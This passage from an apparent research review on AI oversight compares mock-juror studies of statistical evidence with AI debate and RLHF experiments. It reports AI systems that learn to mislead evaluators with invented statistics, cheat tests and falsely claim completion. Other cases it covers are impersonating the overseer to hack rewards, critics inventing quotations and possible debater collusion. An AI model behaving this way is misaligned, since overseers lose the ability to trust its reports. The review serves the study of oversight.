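In the data that Carro and colleagues used for the votes, individuals were right about 61% of the time after the debate. By the formula, a majority vote would then be right 66% of the time, close to what the votes achieved. But if each person is right 25% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Voting makes a group more accurate than its members only when they are right more than half the time.

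Carro and colleagues did not test statistical questions, and there is reason for caution about them. In some experiments, about three-quarters or more of participants accepted a written version of the prosecutor's fallacy. If overseers accepted such an argument from an AI as often, a vote would usually confirm the mistake.

Weighting judgments by confidence might not help either, because the people who are surest about a statistic may be no better at interpreting it. Confidence was a useful guide in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time. But in the Australian tutorial study, confidence in a verdict was unrelated to knowledge of DNA evidence.

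Discussion could work better than voting on such questions. If only one of three overseers notices that the AI has left out the base rate, that overseer would be outvoted, but could persuade the other two by counting cases on paper. The factual questions offered less opportunity for this, because participants couldn't work out the history of a technology they had never heard of. Researchers could compare voting and discussion on arguments that contain the prosecutor's fallacy, with some groups including a person who has already spotted it.

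Such groups would also need protection from pressure to conform. When Carro and colleagues used panels of AI models as overseers, three copies of the same model were right 49% of the time before discussion and 44% after discussing until they agreed. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, members in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, members in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied assigned personas, so the benefit may not have come from the different models. People may not behave like these panels, but the results suggest that overseers should record their own answers before discussion and should not have to reach a consensus.

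### Letting software do the arithmetic

A calculator can multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio more reliably than a person or a committee, but people may not use the answer. Conversion charts already do this calculation, and Morrison and colleagues report that in both of Nance and Morris's experiments, people who received a chart gave the evidence no more weight than people who received only the ratio. Bayer and colleagues tested a graph alongside a full verbal scale, but people given only the scale already did so well that the effect of adding the graph is unclear.

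A language model could do the calculation and explain it, but its explanation can be convincing even when the answer is wrong. *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, then a leading model, on four forensic problems. Each problem was a Bayesian network, a diagram of how possible causes and evidence are connected, with probabilities for each part. The model calculated the likelihood ratio for each problem 100 times and was reliable on the two problems that involved a single piece of evidence and no earlier findings.

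Another problem concerned traces that could pass between a victim and an attacker. Investigators had already found the victim's traces on the suspect, and the model had to calculate how much additional evidence the suspect's traces on the victim provided. The correct likelihood ratio is about 18, because the first finding already suggests that the two people had been in contact, even if the suspect is innocent. In nearly half of its attempts, the model gave about 390, the ratio one gets by ignoring the first finding. A typical wrong answer included the claim that the first finding made no difference.

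Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 would reach a 15% probability of guilt with the correct ratio and 80% with the wrong one. A non-expert who read the model's explanation would be unlikely to notice the mistake.

In the fourth problem, the model made a rarer mistake that reversed the direction of the evidence. The correct ratio was 0.66, which slightly favours innocence, but 4 of the 100 answers were about 1.21, which slightly favours guilt.

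When ordinary software calculated the exact figures and the model only had to explain them, every reported ratio was correct. In one exchange, Keppens suggested to the model that a ratio of 18 made the suspect 18 times more likely to be guilty, and the model correctly rejected this. Newer models may calculate more reliably, but separate software removes the model's calculation errors with little extra effort. Keppens did not test whether the explanations helped people make better decisions.

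The result of a correct calculation still depends on its inputs, including the base rate, the comparison group and the AI's error rate. In the expense-account example, changing one of these could move the chance of fraud from one third to 83% or to 0.5%. If the AI that makes the accusation also chooses the inputs, the manager is still relying on its judgment. The company could instead take the base rate and the AI's error rate from its own audits, and ask someone who knows the employee's work to choose the comparison group. A second AI could search for a more suitable group or for a connection the first had ignored, although a copy of the same model might overlook the same things.

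## Opposing arguments about the same evidence, in court and in AI debate

Courts rely on each side to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence. AI debate uses the same idea, with a second AI looking for flaws in the first one's case. This works only if the people judging the arguments can tell a good objection from a bad one. Researchers have tested whether they can, with mock jurors since the 1980s and, more recently, with people who read arguments between AI systems.

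### Two wrong arguments about a blood type

The second experiment in Thompson and Schumann, about a murder victim's neighbour who wore a bandage, is the closest courtroom counterpart to an AI debate. A detective initially estimates a 10% chance that the neighbour is guilty. By Bayes' rule, a blood match should raise that estimate to 92%.

The 73 students read two arguments about the match. The prosecution argument, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, was that only 1% of people have this blood type, so there is only a 1% chance that someone else left the blood and a 99% chance that the suspect is guilty. The defence argument, known as the defense attorney's fallacy, was that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have the blood type, so the match shows only that the suspect is one of 2,000 people who might have done it. Half of the students read the prosecution argument first, and the rest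 read the defence argument first. After each argument, they marked its logic as correct or incorrect and wrote down what the detective's new estimate should be.

| | Accepted the defence argument | Rejected the defence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the prosecution argument | 14 | 7 |
| Rejected the prosecution argument | 36 | 16 |

Among the students, 68% accepted the defence argument, 29% accepted the prosecution argument, and only 22% saw that both were wrong. Fourteen students accepted both, although the prosecution argument makes the match almost conclusive and the defence argument makes it almost worthless.

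The students' estimates were far too low. On average, they thought the detective should raise the estimate from 10% to 28%. In 56% of the answers, the detective did not revise the estimate, and the students who raised it put it at only 43% on average.

The prosecution argument used bad reasoning, but its estimate of 99% was close to the correct 92%. The defence argument left the detective's estimate at 10%. Yet of the 43 students who accepted exactly one argument, 36 chose the defence's. If an overseer had to pick a winner on this evidence, the side with the worse estimate would usually win.

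A correct argument needs only one more step than the defence argument. Before the blood test, there was a 90% chance that the killer was someone else in the city. The blood type rules out 99 in every 100 of those people, which reduces the 90% to 0.9%. The suspect's 10% is unchanged because he matches. The odds that he is the killer are therefore 10 to 0.9, a probability of 92%. Neither argument included this step, so the experiment can't show whether the students would have recognised a correct argument.

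It also cannot show that the defence argument caused the low estimates. After reading only the prosecution argument, 18 of 37 students left the estimate at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have sensed something wrong with the argument and discarded the evidence too. If so, a bad argument for strong evidence can lead people to give it less weight than they would have with no argument. That explanation is a guess, because no group judged the case without arguments. In the researchers' first experiment, which had no arguments, only 12% of students gave the match no weight, but they were judging a different crime and revising their own estimates.

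The order of the arguments also affected the students' estimates. After reading both, students who had read the prosecution argument first gave an average estimate of 29%, while those who had read the defence argument first averaged 20%. The first estimate seems to have anchored the second.

### Lawyers' arguments in a four-hour trial

Thompson and Schumann suggested that a lawyer who worries about the prosecutor's fallacy might "fight fallacy with fallacy", though this risked leading jurors to ignore the evidence altogether. They tested this in a much more realistic experiment, presented at a conference in 1989 and described by Thompson. The 116 mock jurors watched a four-hour video of a trial based on a California murder case, with experienced criminal lawyers and a real judge. The killer had left blood at the scene, and the defendant's blood had the same genetic markers, which 2% of people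 share. The rest of the case against him was weak.

The researchers made five versions of the trial. In one, the prosecutor argued for the prosecutor's fallacy, and in another the defence lawyer argued for the defense attorney's fallacy. Jurors heard both arguments in a third version and neither in a fourth. The fifth left out the blood evidence. Each fallacious argument took less than a minute of a 10- to 15-minute closing speech.

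At first, half of the jurors voted to convict, with no significant differences between the versions. They then deliberated in groups of six for up to an hour. Afterwards, 70% of those who had heard only the prosecutor's fallacy voted to convict, and they put the chance of guilt at 85% on average. In the other versions, 17% to 30% voted to convict, and the average estimates ranged from 51% to 59%.

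The defence lawyer's argument cancelled the effect of the prosecutor's, but it did not lead jurors to the right answer. Thompson calculated that the blood evidence should have raised their estimates above 90%. The jurors who came closest had heard the prosecutor's fallacy without a rebuttal. Thompson asks how courts should respond if jurors give such evidence its proper weight only when a lawyer tricks them into it.

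However, the 116 participants formed only about four juries for each of the experiment's five versions. Jurors who deliberate together influence each other, so one persuasive juror could have shifted about a quarter of the votes for a version. The result is better evidence that a one-minute argument can affect votes than of how large the effect is. It is also less relevant to an overseer who works alone, because the argument had no measurable effect until jurors discussed the case.

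### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Lawyers can also challenge the expert who supplies the number. In *State v. Carlson*, a Minnesota rape and murder case, the state's supreme court reported that a hair expert had testified to a 1-in-800 chance that hairs on the victim were not the defendant's. The research behind this figure measured how often hairs from different people match, so the testimony, as the court reported it, inverted the probability. The court ruled in 1978 that the jury should not have heard the figure, doubting that even diligent cross-examination would dispel the impression of mathematical precision. The court relied on a law professor's argument about how jurors think, and critics later objected that the professor had offered no evidence for it.

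Cross-examination also depends on what the lawyer knows. In a 1974 case, a lawyer questioned the reliability of neutron activation analysis, a chemical test that Thompson calls notoriously unreliable. The expert answered, "There is no unreliability as far as we are concerned." The lawyer may need another expert's help to spot such an overstatement, and the defendant may be unable to afford one. In a 1980s survey, 50 Californian forensic scientists reported that they rarely presented error rates in court. AI debate has an advantage because the opponent can be as capable as the system it challenges and costs little to run.

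Hans quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors can decide between two experts when they need experts only because they lack that knowledge themselves. In recent trials over whether the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer, for example, scientists testified for both sides, and some juries found for the plaintiffs while others found for the manufacturer. One of the judges thought there was credible evidence on each side, so the split does not show that the jurors were incompetent.

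An opposing expert could make jurors more discerning or only more sceptical. If jurors become more discerning, the expert's criticism lowers their trust in a careless laboratory but not in a careful one, whereas if they only become more sceptical, they trust both less. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as whether an opposing expert testifies.

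None of the mock-juror experiments described here varied both the strength of the evidence and whether jurors heard it challenged. The 1989 trial used only one strength of blood evidence. In the Delaware experiment on mitochondrial DNA, every jury heard both experts, and in Thompson and Newman's study, everyone read a cross-examination of the expert, so neither experiment shows how jurors would have responded without the challenge. These results do not settle whether cross-examination and opposing experts make jurors more discerning.

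Another risk is that people will favour the side they already agree with. In a classic experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one that found executions deter crime and one that did not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and reading the mixed evidence increased the disagreement between them.

### Debates with the right answer on one side

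In most AI debate experiments, one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, so researchers can count how often people side with the right one. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the overseer could not. The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's.

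In a study that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate. Debates had three rounds, with a limit of 100 words a turn. The main comparison between debate and consultancy comes from 172 of the study's 507 participants, each of whom judged a single question.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the arguments | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
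| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after the arguments | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and the middle rows of the table show why debate did better. Among people who began with the wrong answer, similar shares switched after debate (35%) and consultancy (41%). But of those who began with the right answer, 11% abandoned it after debate, compared with 44% after consultancy. The opposing debater mainly protected people from arguments for the wrong answer. Consultancy raised confidence the most but did not improve accuracy.

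The headline figures probably overstate the benefit of debate. The debate group started 10 percentage points behind the consultancy group, and the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered alone before they discussed it. When they are included, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% across 324 people, so a gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than 16.

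Carro and colleagues also tested, with another 89 participants, whether reading a debate on one question helped people answer a different question about the same technology. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants answered correctly 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

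Debate helped most when people began with a false belief about the technology, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but most were still wrong. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the debater defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the opponent argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. A reader who had forgotten or never heard of Concorde could learn the decisive fact from this debate.

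### COVID-19 claims and people's existing views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. The AI model GPT-4o argued for both sides in a debate and for one side in a consultancy. Both formats had three rounds, and participants could question the AI.

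| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Both groups were 7 percentage points more accurate after a debate. This is encouraging because in the death-penalty experiment, opposing evidence pushed people's views further apart. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics the advantage was only about 5 points and was not statistically significant. The 896 sessions in the table came from just 68 people, so the results are less certain than if each session had involved a different person.

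Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

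The comparison depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the experiment it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. From the published results, one can calculate that people were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right in a fraction q of cases, the expected accuracy after consultancy is:

84% × q + 37% × (1 − q)

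When q is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that people achieved after debate. On these figures, an adviser that is right more than 70% of the time would leave people better off than a debate. But the main purpose of oversight is to catch an AI when it is wrong, and in those cases debate has a large advantage. People might also treat an adviser differently if they knew how reliable it was.

### When people know the AI is usually right

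An overseer who knows that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined this situation in *Confirmation bias*.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with an AI model from 2023, and then revised their probabilities. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, it got 75% right. Before the chat, half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

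People who had read both arguments had a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, and both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the AI gave. When the AI's answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs further testing.

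An AI that is right 75% of the time on questions with two options gives the right answer three times as often as the wrong one, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. The effective likelihood ratio, the factor by which people multiplied their odds on the AI's answer, was on average about 2.9 for people who had read both arguments and about 5 for the others. On average, then, the arguments corrected an excess of trust. This comparison is rough, since people also learned other things from the chat.

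But the arguments may not have made people better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Both groups moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was not significantly larger for people who had read both arguments. The probabilities those people gave were also slightly less accurate overall. These results fit a general increase in scepticism better than an improved ability to spot mistakes, although the higher accuracy on questions the AI got wrong is evidence of such an improvement.

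The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, like a script for cross-examining the AI. Experts thought that for every wrong answer, at least one question on the list would point a non-expert in a helpful direction.

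The questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. Looking for evidence is not enough to correct an overseer's mistakes if the overseer mostly finds, or notices, evidence that the AI is right.

The shorter version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), cautions that the researchers did not test debates with several rounds. They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had asked the AI less, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 5.6 for those who did not. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's word on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy without requiring people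 to judge the AI's arguments, but it becomes less useful as the AI comes to know more than the overseer about everything.

### How a dispute about a number differs

The experiments with AI and the 1987 experiment with the blood type differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What people read | Which side was right? | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Schumann | One argument from each side | Neither | How much a blood match proves |
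| Recchia and colleagues, first study | One argument from each side, then a chat with the AI | One | Answers on law, medicine and Lojban |
| Carro and colleagues | Three rounds | One | Facts about science and technology |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, with questions from the overseer | One | Claims about COVID-19 |

None of these experiments was designed to test how people judge AI arguments about the weight of statistical evidence, so predictions about such debates rest on analogy. Some of the statements in Carro and colleagues contain numbers, such as a forecast of 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030. But participants had to decide whether the consulting firm McKinsey had made that forecast, not how much a figure should change their minds.

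One reason for caution is that a statistical argument can mislead without containing a false statement. Concorde was a counterexample to the debater's claim that supersonic airliners did not exist. In the blood-type case, however, it is true that 1% of people have the blood type and that this is about 2,000 people in the city. Each side draws a mistaken conclusion from those figures, so an overseer who checked every fact in the two arguments would not find the mistakes.

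Another reason is that the right answer may lie between the two sides. On a true-or-false question, an overseer who guesses will be right half the time, and anything that exposes the false side will help. But the students could not reach the right answer, 92%, by choosing either argument. An AI debate has the same problem if one system argues that a piece of evidence is conclusive and the other that it is worthless.

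Other differences favour AI debate. The 1987 arguments did not respond to each other, whereas debaters with several rounds can point out each other's mistakes. The two experiments that found a clear benefit both had three rounds, while the study by Recchia and colleagues, with one argument from each side, found no overall benefit. The experiments differed in their questions, models and participants, so this pattern is only suggestive. But a reply could matter a great deal in a dispute about a statistic, because each fallacy leaves out something that the other side has a reason to mention. In the blood-type case, the missing step would fit easily into the 100 words that Carro and colleagues allowed for a turn.

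It is uncertain whether people would believe the correct argument. German law students and professionals did much better when they saw DNA statistics as natural frequencies, which suggests that many people can follow a count of cases. But an expert's explanation of likelihood ratios made little difference to American mock jurors. No one in either experiment argued for a fallacy at the same time.

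### A debate about a flagged email

In the earlier example, a company's monitor flags 2 harmful emails a day and about 20 harmless ones. Suppose it flags an email from an AI agent. The agent argues that the flag means nothing because the monitor raises 20 false alarms a day. A second AI commits the prosecutor's fallacy and puts the chance that the email is harmful at 99.9%.

The true chance is 1 in 11. If overseers respond as the students did, most will accept the agent's defence and some will accept both arguments. Overseers who accept the defence may ignore a harmful email, and those who accept the accusation may shut down the agent, which would be a mistake in 10 of every 11 such cases.

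In a further round, the accuser could reply that the flag has raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11, which is enough to justify reading the email. The agent could reply that the accuser has left out how rare harmful emails are. Together, these replies would give the overseer the information needed to reach the right answer, if each debater spots the other's omission and the overseer follows the corrections.

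The company could make this easier by changing the question. If the overseer has to decide whether the email is harmful, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, and a yes-or-no answer hides the uncertainty. If the question is whether the chance of harm is above or below 50%, one side has the correct answer and can prove it by counting cases. The overseer could also give a probability instead of naming a winner, and reject both arguments if neither is sound. The students in the 1987 experiment who rejected both arguments were right, but they could not have given that answer in a debate where they had to pick a winner.

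An experiment could test these ideas by giving some overseers only the monitor's figures, others the two opening arguments, and others the full exchange with replies. To tell whether debate makes overseers more discerning or only more sceptical, it would need a second company where harmful emails are more common. If 200 of that company's 20,000 daily emails were harmful and the monitor flagged all of them, along with about 20 harmless ones, a flagged email would have a 91% chance of being harmful. If debate makes overseers more discerning, their estimates should be close to 9% at the first company and 91% at the second.

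## What changes when the arguer is trained on the overseer's verdicts

A forensic expert can testify in many trials without learning much about how jurors think, because each jury returns one verdict on all the evidence and usually gives no reasons. An AI system in training gets a separate score for each of thousands of answers, so it can learn to exploit mistakes its scorers have in common. The mock jurors in the forensic experiments read arguments that nobody had tuned to their mistakes, so those experiments may understate how often overseers will go wrong.

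### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose an AI system writes reports on suspicious expense accounts, and its reward for each report is the share of overseers who approve it. The overseers make random mistakes, so they approve 80% of correct reports and 20% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.8 for a correct report and 0.2 for a wrong one, compared with 1 and 0 if the overseers made no mistakes. The smaller difference slows training, but the system still gets more reward for being right.

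Now suppose the overseers also approve 90% of wrong reports that contain the prosecutor's fallacy. (In Thompson and Newman's study, 91% of participants who had heard a likelihood ratio accepted an inverted version of it.) A wrong report with the fallacy then earns 0.9 on average, more than a correct report earns. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures the 0.9 more precisely. The system can learn to use the fallacy without understanding it, because the system's wording varies during training and training strengthens whatever wording scores well.

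A weaker bias would still affect training. If overseers approved only 50% of the reports with the fallacy, correct reports would earn more reward. But whenever the system could not find the right answer, the fallacy would earn more reward than any other mistake.

### What training on approval has produced

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small, now old language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. For questions about a long passage, the reward came from a model trained to predict human ratings. For programming problems, the language model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests, because the evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

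The researchers then asked people to check answers from before and after the training. The 35 people who checked reading answers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
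|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% | 6 points |
| Reading, ratings of general chatbot answers | 47% | 70% | 9 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | 14 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so approval became weaker evidence of correctness. In the first row, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have fallen from about 2.4 to 1.5 even if the evaluators had approved every correct answer.

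Some of the wrong answers used false statistics. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations with figures for the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

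Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so laziness does not explain the results. Time pressure may explain part of them, because the reading passages ran to several thousand words and people with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, and better verdicts should reduce it.

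More recent models also present failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 developer reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. These figures do not show that human ratings caused the behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

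*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users would not give low ratings to answers that make oversight harder, because they prefer fluent, agreeable answers that inspire confidence, even when these lead them to rely on the AI too much.

Facts and figures can be persuasive whether or not they are accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. The most persuasive methods worked largely by filling the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study measured political opinions, so it doesn't show how often such messages lead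 people to a wrong answer. But it suggests that an AI rewarded for persuading people will use more statistics and get more of them wrong.

### Choosing among a hundred patterns

An AI can also mislead people with figures that are all true. Suppose it checks each expense account for 100 independent patterns, each of which appears in 1 in 1,000 honest accounts. About 9.5% of honest accounts will show at least one pattern (1 − 0.999^100). Even if every fraudulent account does too, the likelihood ratio for finding at least one pattern is 1/0.095, or about 10, instead of the 1,000 that the rate for a single pattern would suggest.

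Among the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example, the AI would report about 950 honest employees along with the 5 guilty ones, so the chance that a reported employee is guilty would be about 0.5%. Yet in each report, the AI could truthfully state that only 1 honest account in 1,000 shows the pattern in question.

How much the search weakens the evidence depends on how often fraudulent accounts show the reported pattern. If each fraudulent account shows one of the 100 patterns at random, each pattern appears in about 1% of fraudulent accounts and 0.1% of honest ones, which again gives a ratio of about 10. But if every fraudulent account shows the same pattern and the AI reports it, the ratio is still 1,000, however many other patterns the AI tried. A manager should ask how many patterns the AI checked and how common the reported one is among known frauds.

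Training could encourage this kind of search even if nobody requests it. If overseers approve reports that cite rare patterns without asking how many patterns the AI tried, a system that searches more widely will earn more approval.

### Searching many people for one DNA profile

Police who have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect can compare it with thousands of profiles in a database. Experts have disagreed about whether a match found this way is weaker evidence.

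The US National Research Council's 1992 report warned that a DNA profile shared by 1 person in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up by coincidence among 1,000 people (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999, *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*). It advised investigators to test further DNA sites after a database match, and to present only the results from those sites at trial.

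*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 report, compares searching a DNA database to repeatedly tossing 20 coins. The chance of getting 20 heads is roughly one in a million on a single attempt, but it becomes likely with enough attempts. The chapter suggests multiplying the random-match probability by the number of profiles searched. After a search of 1,000 profiles, a probability of 1 in a million would become 1 in 1,000.

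Donnelly and Friedman object that the calculation addresses whether the source is someone in the database, when the trial is about whether one particular person is the source. If that person is innocent, the chance that he would match is still 1 in a million, no matter how many others the police tested. The search slightly strengthens the case against him, because it rules out everyone else in the database.

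Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, imagine a database of everyone on Earth. If exactly one person matches and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person must be the source. By the council's reasoning, the match would be worthless as evidence, because a search of everyone was certain to find a match.

Both approaches can give the same final answer. Suppose a million people are equally likely to be the source, 1,000 of them are in the database, and exactly one of those matches:

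| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this man the source? | About 1 to 1 million | About 1 million | About 1 to 1 |
| Is someone in the database the source? | 1 to 999 | 1,000 | About 1 to 1 |

*DNA database matches* (2020) makes the same point, that the posterior odds are settled and the dispute is over which likelihood ratio to report. Donnelly and Friedman are right that the first row fits the question at trial. But a juror who hears "1 in a million" must also realise that, without other evidence, the man began as one of a million possible sources, so the chance that he is the source is only about 50% even after the match.

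*Trawling Genetic Databases* (Scurich and John, 2011) found that mock jurors were less likely to convict when a match came from a database search than when police already suspected the defendant. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of the probability of guilt. Scurich and John link this to people's reluctance to convict on statistics alone. In a second study, the council's argument led to fewer convictions and the opposing statistical argument to more. Overseers might likewise believe an AI's estimate but refuse to act on it, so researchers should measure both beliefs and decisions.

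An AI that searches 10,000 accounts for one pattern that every fraud shows is like police searching a DNA database. The ratio stays at 1,000, and the low base rate reflects how many employees might be guilty. Searching one account for 100 patterns is different because no crime-scene trace determines which pattern matters. Balding and Donnelly reject reducing the ratio even when police compare one person's DNA with traces from many unsolved crimes. But there the true source of a trace is certain to match it, whereas any given one of the 100 patterns may be absent from a fraudulent employee's account.

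### Training with an opponent

Developers increasingly use a second AI model to score answers, because human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when the scoring model is weaker than the model being trained. RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning rewards without doing the task properly. The researchers used competition mathematics problems and kept the known answers out of training, using them only to measure accuracy.

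When the stronger model simply submitted solutions, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert text that impersonated the AI overseer or an opposing debater. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The overseer's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The more the overseer favoured the solution, the lower the critic's reward. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines, although the gain was only 2 percentage points. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Developers who don't know the right answers can't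 tell when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't make the model worse if they continue too long.

The critic also learned to exploit the overseer. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they could cut short a valid but complicated objection. Even with limits, the critic used bold type, capital letters and trivial complaints about wording. When the researchers weakened the overseer, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the first debater reply then improved the overseer's verdicts, although that debater also began to use capitals and accusations.

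In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue a client's case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may lie, because developers use only the first debater's solution after deployment. They warn that debate works only if both sides try to win, since two AIs could collude to fool the overseer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI critics on programming and logic problems without training the models. In three of five model pairings, a critic reduced the AI overseer's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from a single critique. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the overseer at spotting wrong answers. Those overseers also checked the answers much less often once they had a critique to read,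 and summarised the critique as if it were testimony.

These results make debate a promising defence against adaptation, but neither study used human overseers. The tasks also had definite answers, so a critic could point to a wrong step or a failed test. In a dispute about a base rate or a comparison group, the critic may have no such decisive evidence.

### Safeguards that most jurors lack

A company can check an AI's reports in ways that most jurors cannot check an expert. It can require a fixed format for the reports, state the base rate before the AI examines any accounts, investigate a random sample, and ask other AI systems for objections.

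Auditing a sample of reports can change what training rewards. In the example with overseers who fall for the prosecutor's fallacy, a wrong report earned 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Suppose auditors investigate some reports at random and replace the overseers' score with 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. Correct reports then earn more on average than wrong ones if the auditors check more than 1 report in 11. If the auditors give wrong reports −1 instead of 0, checking more than 1 in 21 is enough.

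The calculation depends on the auditors finding the truth. An accountant can often find out whether an expense claim was genuine, but there may be no equivalent check for a claim that an AI system is safe. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who read a few answers to see whether a model has improved can be misled too.

Running the AI on accounts that auditors have cleared can show how often it misreads them and can also reveal selective searching. If its whole search turns up a suspicious pattern in about 95 of 1,000 cleared accounts, the manager knows that a report has a likelihood ratio of at most about 10, however rare the AI says the pattern is.

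A fixed format protects less reliably if the system is trained against it. Kenton and colleagues required the model to write its solutions in numbered steps with length limits, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. Showing the overseer two solutions side by side also failed, because the model learned to exploit the overseer faster than with one solution. A rule that requires counts of fraudulent and honest accounts may do better, because it gives the overseer a number they need. But the company should also decide in advance which patterns the AI may count.

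Adaptation can help the overseer when the rewards are sound. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers. Training led it to ignore the instructions and solve the problems, because correct solutions won approval more easily.

### Studying the people who supervise

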